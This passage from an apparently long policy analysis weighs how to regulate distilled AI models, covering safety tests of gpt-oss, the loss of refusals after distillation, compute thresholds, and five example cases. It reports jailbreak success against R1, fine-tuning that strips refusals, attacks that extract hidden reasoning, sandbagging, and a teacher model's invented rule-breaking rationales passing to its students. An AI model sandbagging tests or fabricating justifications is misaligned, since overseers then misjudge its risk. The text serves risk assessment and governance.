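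OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI therefore judged that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier of open models, and released it.

The study's testers probably came closer to the model's limit than an outsider would, because few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining, so the testers also checked whether an attacker could make the model more capable by restoring the missing texts. This would probably not help much, since o4-mini, another OpenAI model, had trained on the full datasets and did about as well on the biology tests.

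Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, including their small training sets, simple tools and lack of further pretraining. They also worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence, but OpenAI chose the limit and decided whether the model had crossed it.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's two questions address a model's absolute risk, measured against a fixed limit such as High, and its marginal risk, measured against what people can already use. Raman and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case, so that developers can tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one.

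A rule based only on marginal risk could let danger build up in small steps. SecureBio measured a lead of about 4 points for gpt-oss. If six developers in turn each released a model 4 points better than the last, the best open model would gain 24 points, though no single release would look like a large increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expect that, at the present pace, even small open models could reach High.

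An absolute limit has the opposite weakness, because it can block a model even when several public models already exceed the limit. Withholding that model adds little or no protection and prevents researchers from using it.

The marginal risk of releasing a distilled student is measured against what people could do without it, which depends on whether its teacher is public. DeepSeek published R1 together with its students, and the base models were already public, so anyone with the skill and about $11,000 could have made an 8-billion-parameter student like DeepSeek's. Publishing one mainly saved people that work, though it still mattered because far more people can run a finished model than can distill one. When a company distills a private teacher, nobody else can make the same student, and the release could add its full advantage over the best existing open models. A marginal-risk test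 is therefore strictest for students of closed teachers, provided that the testers know the teacher was closed.

The choice of comparison model also matters. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open rivals, so they probably underestimated the rivals' capabilities and overstated the advance gpt-oss made, which errs on the side of caution. Closed models make a poor baseline because their owners can still restrict their use and because they improve quickly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for another of its models that November. If testers had measured marginal risk against the best closed model, a student that would have stood out in August would have seemed to add little risk three months later.

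### What distillation adds to dangerous abilities

Most published tests of dangerous ability cover large models, so there is little evidence on small students. The gpt-oss study includes one direct experiment on distillation, in which Wallace and colleagues had an internal model, a forerunner of o3, solve the training challenges, then fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful attempts. They also tried having gpt-oss reword the solutions first to bring them closer to its own style. Neither version raised gpt-oss's score. It had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and it failed mostly because it lacked general skill at long tasks, which a few hundred solved challenges might not fix. A weaker base model could gain more, as the Llama students did in mathematics.

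OpenAI later studied a more typical student in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. Its researchers trained two versions of one pretrained model on the work of the same teacher. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other learned from what a customer normally sees, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. The tasks were programming and defensive security, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study.

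After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. The results were mixed after the researchers trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher budgets.

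OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The company also has a commercial reason to hide it, and the result after reinforcement learning supports the conclusion only for people with the most computing power. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attacks that try to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. But the student that did better at lower computing budgets had learned only from answers, summaries and tool use, which customers still receive. Because both students learned from the teacher, the comparison measures only what the exact reasoning traces add, not the full effect of distillation.

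It is unclear why the order changed. Students of full traces may learn to reason at length, which helps only when they have room to do so, while students of summaries may learn a more compact style. Researchers also disagree about the value of traces in general. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that earlier comparisons of distillation and reinforcement learning conflict. A tester who measured the two students only after fine-tuning, or at only one level of computing, would have missed the change and ranked them wrongly for some users.

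Training a model on harmless-looking outputs, such as ordinary programming help, can make it more capable of harm, because attackers need many of the same skills.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, puts the strongest open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, including Claude Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

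The open models did less well on a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest closed model even when it came out. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

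The lag may not stay this short. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but fell far short of the leading American models, as one would expect if the gap had widened again after April.

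These are large models, and small students probably lag further behind. But large open models can serve as teachers, so the lag roughly indicates when anyone could distill today's frontier skills. This lag doesn't apply to biology, since AISI tested only cybersecurity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the most advanced models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60 percent.

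A small student would probably not inherit all of its teacher's specialist knowledge. Wallace and colleagues observe that many harmful abilities depend more on combining facts about the world than on reasoning, and small students have gained little on tests of specialist facts. Web access could make up for some of this. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology, the improvement came mainly from web access and the removal of refusals. A biology test of a small student should therefore include a browser, even if the developer releases the model without one.

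### Whether students keep the safeguards

A student could learn from its teacher to refuse harmful requests, or keep its base model's refusals, but DeepSeek did little to encourage either. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1 went through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts, but finds no record of safety training for the students. DeepSeek's description of the dataset suggests that an unfinished version of R1 wrote the traces the students learned from, so their teacher may not have completed that stage.

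*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom, compared all six students with models from before distillation. It used a Chinese benchmark that covers areas such as discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of rights. The benchmark measures whether a model recognises and declines risky requests, not whether it could carry out an attack. Each cell of the table gives the percentage before distillation, then the percentage after it.

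| Student | Recognises risky content | Refuses risky questions | Gives harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5, 54.4 | 59.0, 59.0 | 15.8, 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0, 66.5 | 64.2, 60.5 | 7.1, 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2, 76.5 | 60.7, 59.4 | 3.7, 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6, 81.9 | 63.9, 59.4 | 0.0, 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7, 82.1 | 63.7, 62.9 | 0.0, 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4, 82.6 | 52.5, 55.1 | 6.9, 3.5 |

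Four students became worse at recognising risky content and two became better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest Qwen model had little safety knowledge to lose and that the Llama 8B model benefited from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's dataset. Every student became worse at recognising discrimination. Harmful answers became rarer in four students and slightly more common in the two that had given none before. The three largest students all finished within a point of each other on recognition, at about 82 percent, though their starting scores differed by more than 4 points. Their shared dataset may have influenced this skill more than the base model did.

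None of the students were as cautious as their teacher, R1. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which uses the same measures, R1 refused 67.6 percent of the risky questions and gave no harmful answers. But R1's results depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania who attacked R1 with 50 harmful prompts and succeeded with every one.

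To represent the models before distillation, Zhang and colleagues used versions that Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students started from versions without that training. The comparison therefore overstates how much caution these two students lost in distillation.

Two other evaluations were fairly consistent in finding that distillation weakens safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original model in every safety test, and it calls for more safety training after distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that students fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning systematically lose safeguards, whether or not they reason at length before answering. The Chinese results suggest that weak base models are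 the exception.

Deliberately distilling good behaviour can also fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes models that were trained on a teacher's answers to resist attacks in many languages, but became easier to attack. The paper attributes this to ambiguous examples near the line between safe and unsafe, weaknesses picked up from the teacher, and the students forgetting things they had learned before. Removing the ambiguous examples helped, and made two of the models safer than they were before distillation, but their reasoning got somewhat worse.

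Students don't take on all of a teacher's habits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained models for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which censors its answers on topics sensitive in China. Across 76 pairs of questions, the teacher was 45 points more censored on these topics than on comparable ones, while the students stayed at the level of their American base model. The researchers' company, CTGT, publishes finance models like these, so it has an interest in the result.

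Other habits do pass from teacher to student. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), a small study posted on a discussion forum, used a teacher that researchers had trained to favour gambles and that sometimes invented reasons for breaking a rule. Students from three model families, including DeepSeek's Llama 8B student, picked up the same habit even when no answer in their training data broke a rule. Censorship may behave differently because it shows only when the topic comes up, and financial questions seldom touch on Chinese politics, while a way of reasoning can appear in every trace.

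Safety training can restore many of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions and reasoning, and the refusal rate rose by 18 points without a marked loss of reasoning ability. Such training protects ordinary users but should not affect a release decision much, because attackers can undo it.

### Who pays for the tests, and when

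One objection to capability tests is that they come only after the developer has paid for the training. This is a reasonable concern for a frontier model, but distilling a student may cost only a few thousand dollars, and the developer can still use the result privately. A company that also trained the teacher has more to lose, but it can test the teacher first, since in most subjects the student could not plausibly score higher. Tests can also begin before training ends, as Wallace and colleagues showed with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss.

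A developer that tests its own model just before release has already paid for it and will want it to pass, which makes impartial judgement difficult. This is an argument for independent testers.

Cost is a stronger objection. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing, about 90 times the $11,000 it costs to distill an 8-billion-parameter student. Requiring small developers to match that budget would in practice prevent them from releasing their models.

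Running tests is much cheaper than retraining the model. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at the simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Running all of these tests on one model would cost no more than about $860 at the price AISI gives for GLM-5.2 ($46 per 100 million tokens), or $22 at the price for DeepSeek V4-Pro ($1.19). The main expense is the staff who write the tests and keep them secret, which a public institute can spread over many models.

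AISI also saves effort by testing only the open models most likely to lead in cybersecurity. A regulator could similarly exempt students that score well below an already tested open model on general benchmarks. The exemption would have to exclude students trained mainly on security or biology, which could score poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in those subjects.

### How test scores can mislead

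Some test questions leak into training data, and a student can pick them up from web pages in its base model's pretraining or from traces in which its teacher reproduces questions it saw earlier. To limit this, Wallace and colleagues tested with TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols came from experts who had used them in their own laboratories and had not published them online. During the security tests, they blocked websites that held solutions and any page containing a challenge's hidden text, and saw no sign of cheating.

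Leaked answers raise a student's score, so under an absolute limit they cause false alarms rather than missed dangers. A marginal limit compares the student with models already available, and if those models have seen the questions and the student has not, the student will look like less of an advance than it is. Fresh questions therefore matter even more for a marginal comparison than for an absolute one.

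Under-elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out all of a model's ability, always makes a model look safer. AISI says it probably underestimated its open models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise them. The open models' refusals were hardly an obstacle, since V4-Pro declined tasks only occasionally and the testers then asked again. If a developer has deliberately trained a model to fail tests, an independent tester with the weights has an advantage over one who can only send questions, because further training may bring the hidden ability back.

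A safety margin can cover part of what testers miss. Suppose a regulator considers a student dangerous at 50 percent on some test, and reinforcement learning usually adds 10 points to students that have not had it. A tester who can't run that training could treat 40 percent as the limit. The margin is hard to choose because the gains vary. Training on about 800 well-chosen examples raised the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student by 24 points on one mathematics exam, while none of the extra methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than 4 points on their security challenges.

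No margin can fully cover later improvement, because better teachers and training data keep appearing after release. The elicitation tests run by OpenAI's researchers, AISI and others measure what current methods can bring out. A regulator can repeat the tests on a model that is already public, but can then use the results only to warn defenders and inform the next decision. The problem of later improvement matters less where other open models of similar quality exist, since an attacker could apply the new methods to those instead. It matters most for a student that leads all other open models in a dangerous subject, and such a student should have the widest margin.

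A model's ability also grows with the computation its user spends on each task. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the measured scores and estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. At V4-Pro's price, 367 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would cost about $11, so an attacker is limited by the need to recognise a success and avoid notice, rather than by money. Wallace and colleagues consider this many attempts feasible for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses, but risky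 against a live system, whose owner may see them.

Extra computation raises scores in some subjects but not others. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, the score did not rise. The same method had raised the score of DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter Qwen student by 28 points on a mathematics exam. A test report that gives scores at several computing budgets, up to the largest a realistic attacker could afford, would show whether extra computation helps in the subject tested. This matters more for small students than for large models because each attempt costs so little.

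## Rules that combine compute and capability, tried on five cases

Counting operations is cheap, but it gives a regulator little information about a distilled student. Testing the student gives much more, though it can cost more than making the student did. Several designs combine the two so that a regulator tests only some models. They differ in whether they select models by the student's own compute, the teacher's compute, the developer's budget, or a comparison with other models.

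### Four designs

Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter and base the safety measures required of the developer on tests of the models it selects. The regulator may demand precautions from the start, but the developer should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds few operations, and outsiders fine-tune the same model many times over. A fine-tuned model's count is then that of its base. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student, whose base took 6.55 × 10^24 FLOP, would perform like a model trained with 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimates cover many techniques besides distillation, so they indicate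 only roughly how much a pretraining count can understate a model's capability.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the law presumes that a student is as risky as a model above the threshold if its teacher's training exceeded that threshold. The student's developer can overturn the presumption by testing the student. The trigger comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who would give legal duties to any student of a teacher above the threshold. The rebuttal comes from Article 52(2) of the AI Act, which lets a provider above 10^25 FLOP argue that its model carries no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues note that this argument is hard to make just before pretraining, when the provider can only point to similar models. A distiller can make the argument more easily, because fine-tuning takes days or weeks and the student is then ready to test.

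A third approach applies the rules to companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, offers sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount or count only spending on compute. The paper leaves the duties open, but they could cover things no model test would find, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or screens for staff who might sabotage its systems.

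The argument rests partly on small models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini probably took less than 10^26 operations, yet o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any compute rule has to answer, such as whether a model inherits the status of an above-threshold model that discovered its improved architecture. The same question arises when a model is distilled from a teacher above the threshold. A rule based on the developer's budget avoids it.

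They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. The comparison suits models that a company runs on its own servers better than it suits open weights, because once people have downloaded the weights, the risk no longer depends on how well the company runs itself.

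Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to rules triggered by dangerous capabilities, because such rules would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. The rebuttable presumption largely avoids this problem, since a developer that doesn't test stays under the duties. But it gives developers a reason to test badly, because weak elicitation produces the low score they need to escape those duties.

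The fourth design is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest, as an example, a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, and aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also consider reviews twice a year and continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which they tentatively prefer. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for compute doubling between reviews. A formula tied to the largest run would make planning harder for developers, and leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

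Such a threshold rises, but one meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the frontier grew fourfold each year for two years, a rising threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would reach 1.6 × 10^26. A threshold tied to constant ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 even at the slowest of those rates, about 140 times lower. A rising threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but more and more models distilled from older frontier models would fall below it.

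An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to hold ability constant in another way. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos record that the final version replaced this test with fixed amounts of compute and money.

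A waiting period is the least developed variant. A developer would keep a model's weights private until models of comparable ability were already open, which applies the marginal-risk test that OpenAI used for gpt-oss to the timing of a release. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, so a model at the closed frontier might have to wait about that long. But if the rule binds every developer, the wait ends only when someone outside the rule publishes a comparable model. A workable version would need a maximum length, or an absolute limit below which no developer has to wait.

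### Five cases

Only the first case is a real model. The other four are invented, partly from figures given earlier.

- **Llama student.** DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, which it published in January 2025 together with its teacher, R1.
- **Hidden teacher.** A company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never deploys it, and publishes a 10-billion-parameter student that took 9 × 10^23.
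- **Hobbyist.** One person fine-tunes Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 public traces from QwQ-32B. Nine hours on an eight-chip machine cost about $144 at $2 a chip-hour.
- **Large laboratory.** A leading company publishes a small open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Google does with its Gemma series. Suppose that its own count is below 10^25 FLOP and that it learned partly from a private teacher above that level.
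- **Specialist.** A small team fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on traces from R1 about breaking into computer systems. The base took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding R1 brings the total to 5.1 × 10^24.

In the table, "examined" means the rule would require the developer to test the model or accept duties that include testing. The fixed thresholds are all 10^25 FLOP, and the teacher-compute rule adds all of the teacher's training compute.

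| Rule | Llama student | Hidden teacher | Hobbyist | Large laboratory | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compute threshold | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined |
| Teacher-compute rule | too close to call | examined | not examined | examined | not examined |
| Student-capability rule | examined | examined | examined | examined | examined |
| Compute filter, then tests | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined |
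| Rebuttable presumption | not examined | examined | not examined | examined | not examined |
| Developer rule ($1 billion a year) | unclear | examined if the company spends enough | not examined | examined | not examined |
| Moving threshold | unclear | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined |
| Waiting period | published at once | held back if it leads open models | published at once | depends on the margin | held back if testers cover its subject |

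The plain threshold and the filter select none of the five models, while the student-capability rule selects all of them. Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP would not fix it. The filter would then select the Llama student, the hobbyist's model and the specialist, but it would still miss the student of the hidden teacher, which falls a tenth below that cutoff.

**The Llama student** needed at most a light check, because outsiders could have remade it from R1 and the public base for about $8,000. The plain threshold therefore gives a reasonable result, but only by luck, since it would also have let the student through if R1 had stayed private. The teacher-compute rule could wrongly flag the student because of accounting details that change the total by a few percent. That would cause legal uncertainty and delay for a model that others could soon have remade.

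A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest known training run, would have been just as uncertain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Pistillo and Villalobos report that no known model had passed 10^26 by the end of 2024. The threshold was therefore between 3.8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and the student's 6.56 × 10^24 falls inside that range. The developer rule depends on DeepSeek's total yearly spending, which can't be inferred from the $5.6 million it published for training. A capability test would probably have cleared the student. Seven months later, gpt-oss did slightly better in biology than a newer version of R1, and OpenAI still placed gpt-oss below its High capability level.

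**The hidden teacher** leads to the most harmful kind of error. If its student outperforms all other open models in a dangerous subject, publishing it makes all of that extra capability openly available, and nobody can undo the release. The plain threshold, the filter and the moving threshold all miss the student because they count only its own 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The presumption and the teacher-compute rule catch it, as long as the authorities know the teacher exists.

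The developer rule works well only if the company is large. At $2 a chip-hour, the teacher's training costs about $74 million, far below $1 billion, so the rule would miss a newcomer that puts its money into one big run. It would still cover a leading laboratory, which also pays for experiments, staff and other models.

**The hobbyist** could trigger a false alarm. Running AISI's cyber tests on each of the 80,000 modified versions of Llama, at the higher price of about $860, would cost $69 million. Adversarial training at $1 million each, the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker, would cost $80 billion. A rule requiring tests of every model would therefore stop most hobbyists from publishing, or lead them to publish anonymously.

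The presumption doesn't apply to this hobbyist because QwQ-32B probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Had the public traces come from a closed frontier model, it would have imposed a large laboratory's duties on a $144 project. A better arrangement is to test the base model thoroughly before its release, including after fine-tuning on good traces, and to let small fine-tunes rely on that result. SB 1047 was similar in that a fine-tune of a covered model became a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million; otherwise it counted as a derivative of the original. Because a compute threshold can't detect a small but effective set of traces, the arrangement depends on the base model's testers having tried such sets themselves.

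**The large laboratory** can afford tests, and its small model may lead the open field. Under rules that don't examine that model, the public depends on the company's goodwill. That worked with gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested voluntarily. The teacher-compute rule is too strict, because a model keeps the duties of a frontier model even if it passes every test. Under the presumption, the developer could use tests like OpenAI's to rebut it. Under a waiting period, the result depends on what counts as comparable. SecureBio put gpt-oss 3 to 5 points ahead of the best open rival it tested. A rule that allowed no lead would have delayed the release, and one that allowed 5 points would have permitted it.

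Unlike any model-by-model rule, the developer rule can account for risks that arise when a company's models are combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and one much weaker model that has it. The two could be alarming together even if neither is alone. But once both models are open, anyone can combine them, and supervising the company no longer helps.

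**The specialist** falls outside every rule that counts operations or money, and a mistake again can't be undone. The developer rule doesn't cover it, both because the team is small and because the sample wording counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of tasks. The presumption would apply if its teacher were a closed frontier model, but its developers have little reason to name the teacher. Only tests in the right subject catch this model. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models can be dangerous and leave them partly to other laws.

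According to Erben and colleagues, compute thresholds would fail altogether if companies stopped scaling up pretraining and instead improved existing base models with later training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this at the frontier, where training runs kept growing. DeepSeek's small distilled models are already made this way. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that compute may soon be a poor guide to risk because of distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models, and they advise the EU's AI Office to reconsider how it uses the thresholds.

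### What the designs need in practice

| Design | What developers must disclose | Who must judge it | Who pays most | Main gap abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then tests | pretraining compute of the model or its base | testers for a few selected models | large developers and the regulator | foreign base models with unpublished figures |
| Rebuttable presumption | every teacher, and whether it is above the threshold | testers who can repeat the developer's tests on the weights | the student's developer | closed foreign teachers |
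| Developer rule | yearly spending on AI development | auditors of company practice | a handful of large companies | companies outside the country's jurisdiction |
| Moving threshold | compute of the largest training runs | a standing expert body | the regulator | unreported foreign runs |
| Waiting period | test scores, not compute | testers for the new model and its open rivals | whoever leads the open field | foreign developers who publish anyway |

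Most of these disclosures would rest on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute. None has an independent technical way to check the figures, or to detect developers who get around a threshold by distillation. Some monitoring tools exist, such as cloud companies' billing records and software that has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and about 4 more years to spread widely enough.

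Even with good meters, compute monitoring would be set at the wrong scale for distillation. The revoked American executive order required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The eight-chip machine that could fine-tune the Llama student in three weeks peaks at about 8 × 10^15, some 12,000 times less. Early notice doesn't help much either. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify the authority three to four weeks before training begins, but such a machine could train the smallest DeepSeek student in about 11 hours. For students, a notice shortly before publication would be more useful than one before training.

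Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They intend this to find hidden training runs, but a distilled student stands out in the same way even when its developer has reported every operation correctly. An authority could therefore use the mismatch as a reason to ask about teacher models. The check works on any model the authority can run, including those from foreign and anonymous developers, although it would usually come after release for those models.

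Testers are scarce, and Erben and colleagues forecast that there could be anywhere from 25 to about 2,000 models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, which is one reason they favour a higher threshold. Britain's AISI tests unreleased models only by agreement with their developers. According to Lawfare, US executive branch officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Such a body might hire experts more easily than a ministry could, but hobbyists and specialist developers would not be members.

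No single country can apply any of these designs to everyone. The AI Act covers foreign providers that place models on the EU market, but Erben and colleagues estimate that around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so checking a provider's figures would often require another government's help. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their rule to cover five to ten American companies. It would not cover a Chinese developer unless Congress extended it to companies that merely offer their models in the United States.

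*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, counts three US states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may count compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in its neighbour. ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't know in advance whether a distilled model would be cleared for release, and outsiders can't check whether the decisions are based on compute, test results or something else.

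Hosting platforms offer another way to reach small and foreign developers. Meyers and colleagues point out that sites hosting many models have become influential intermediaries, and the AI Act hardly deals with them. A platform could ask every uploader, in any country, to name the base model and the teachers and to attach any test results. Most hobbyists would comply because they want people to find their models. The maker of a model specialized in a dangerous subject could lie on the form or post the file elsewhere, so the platform would still need to run its own tests on models that stand out in such subjects.
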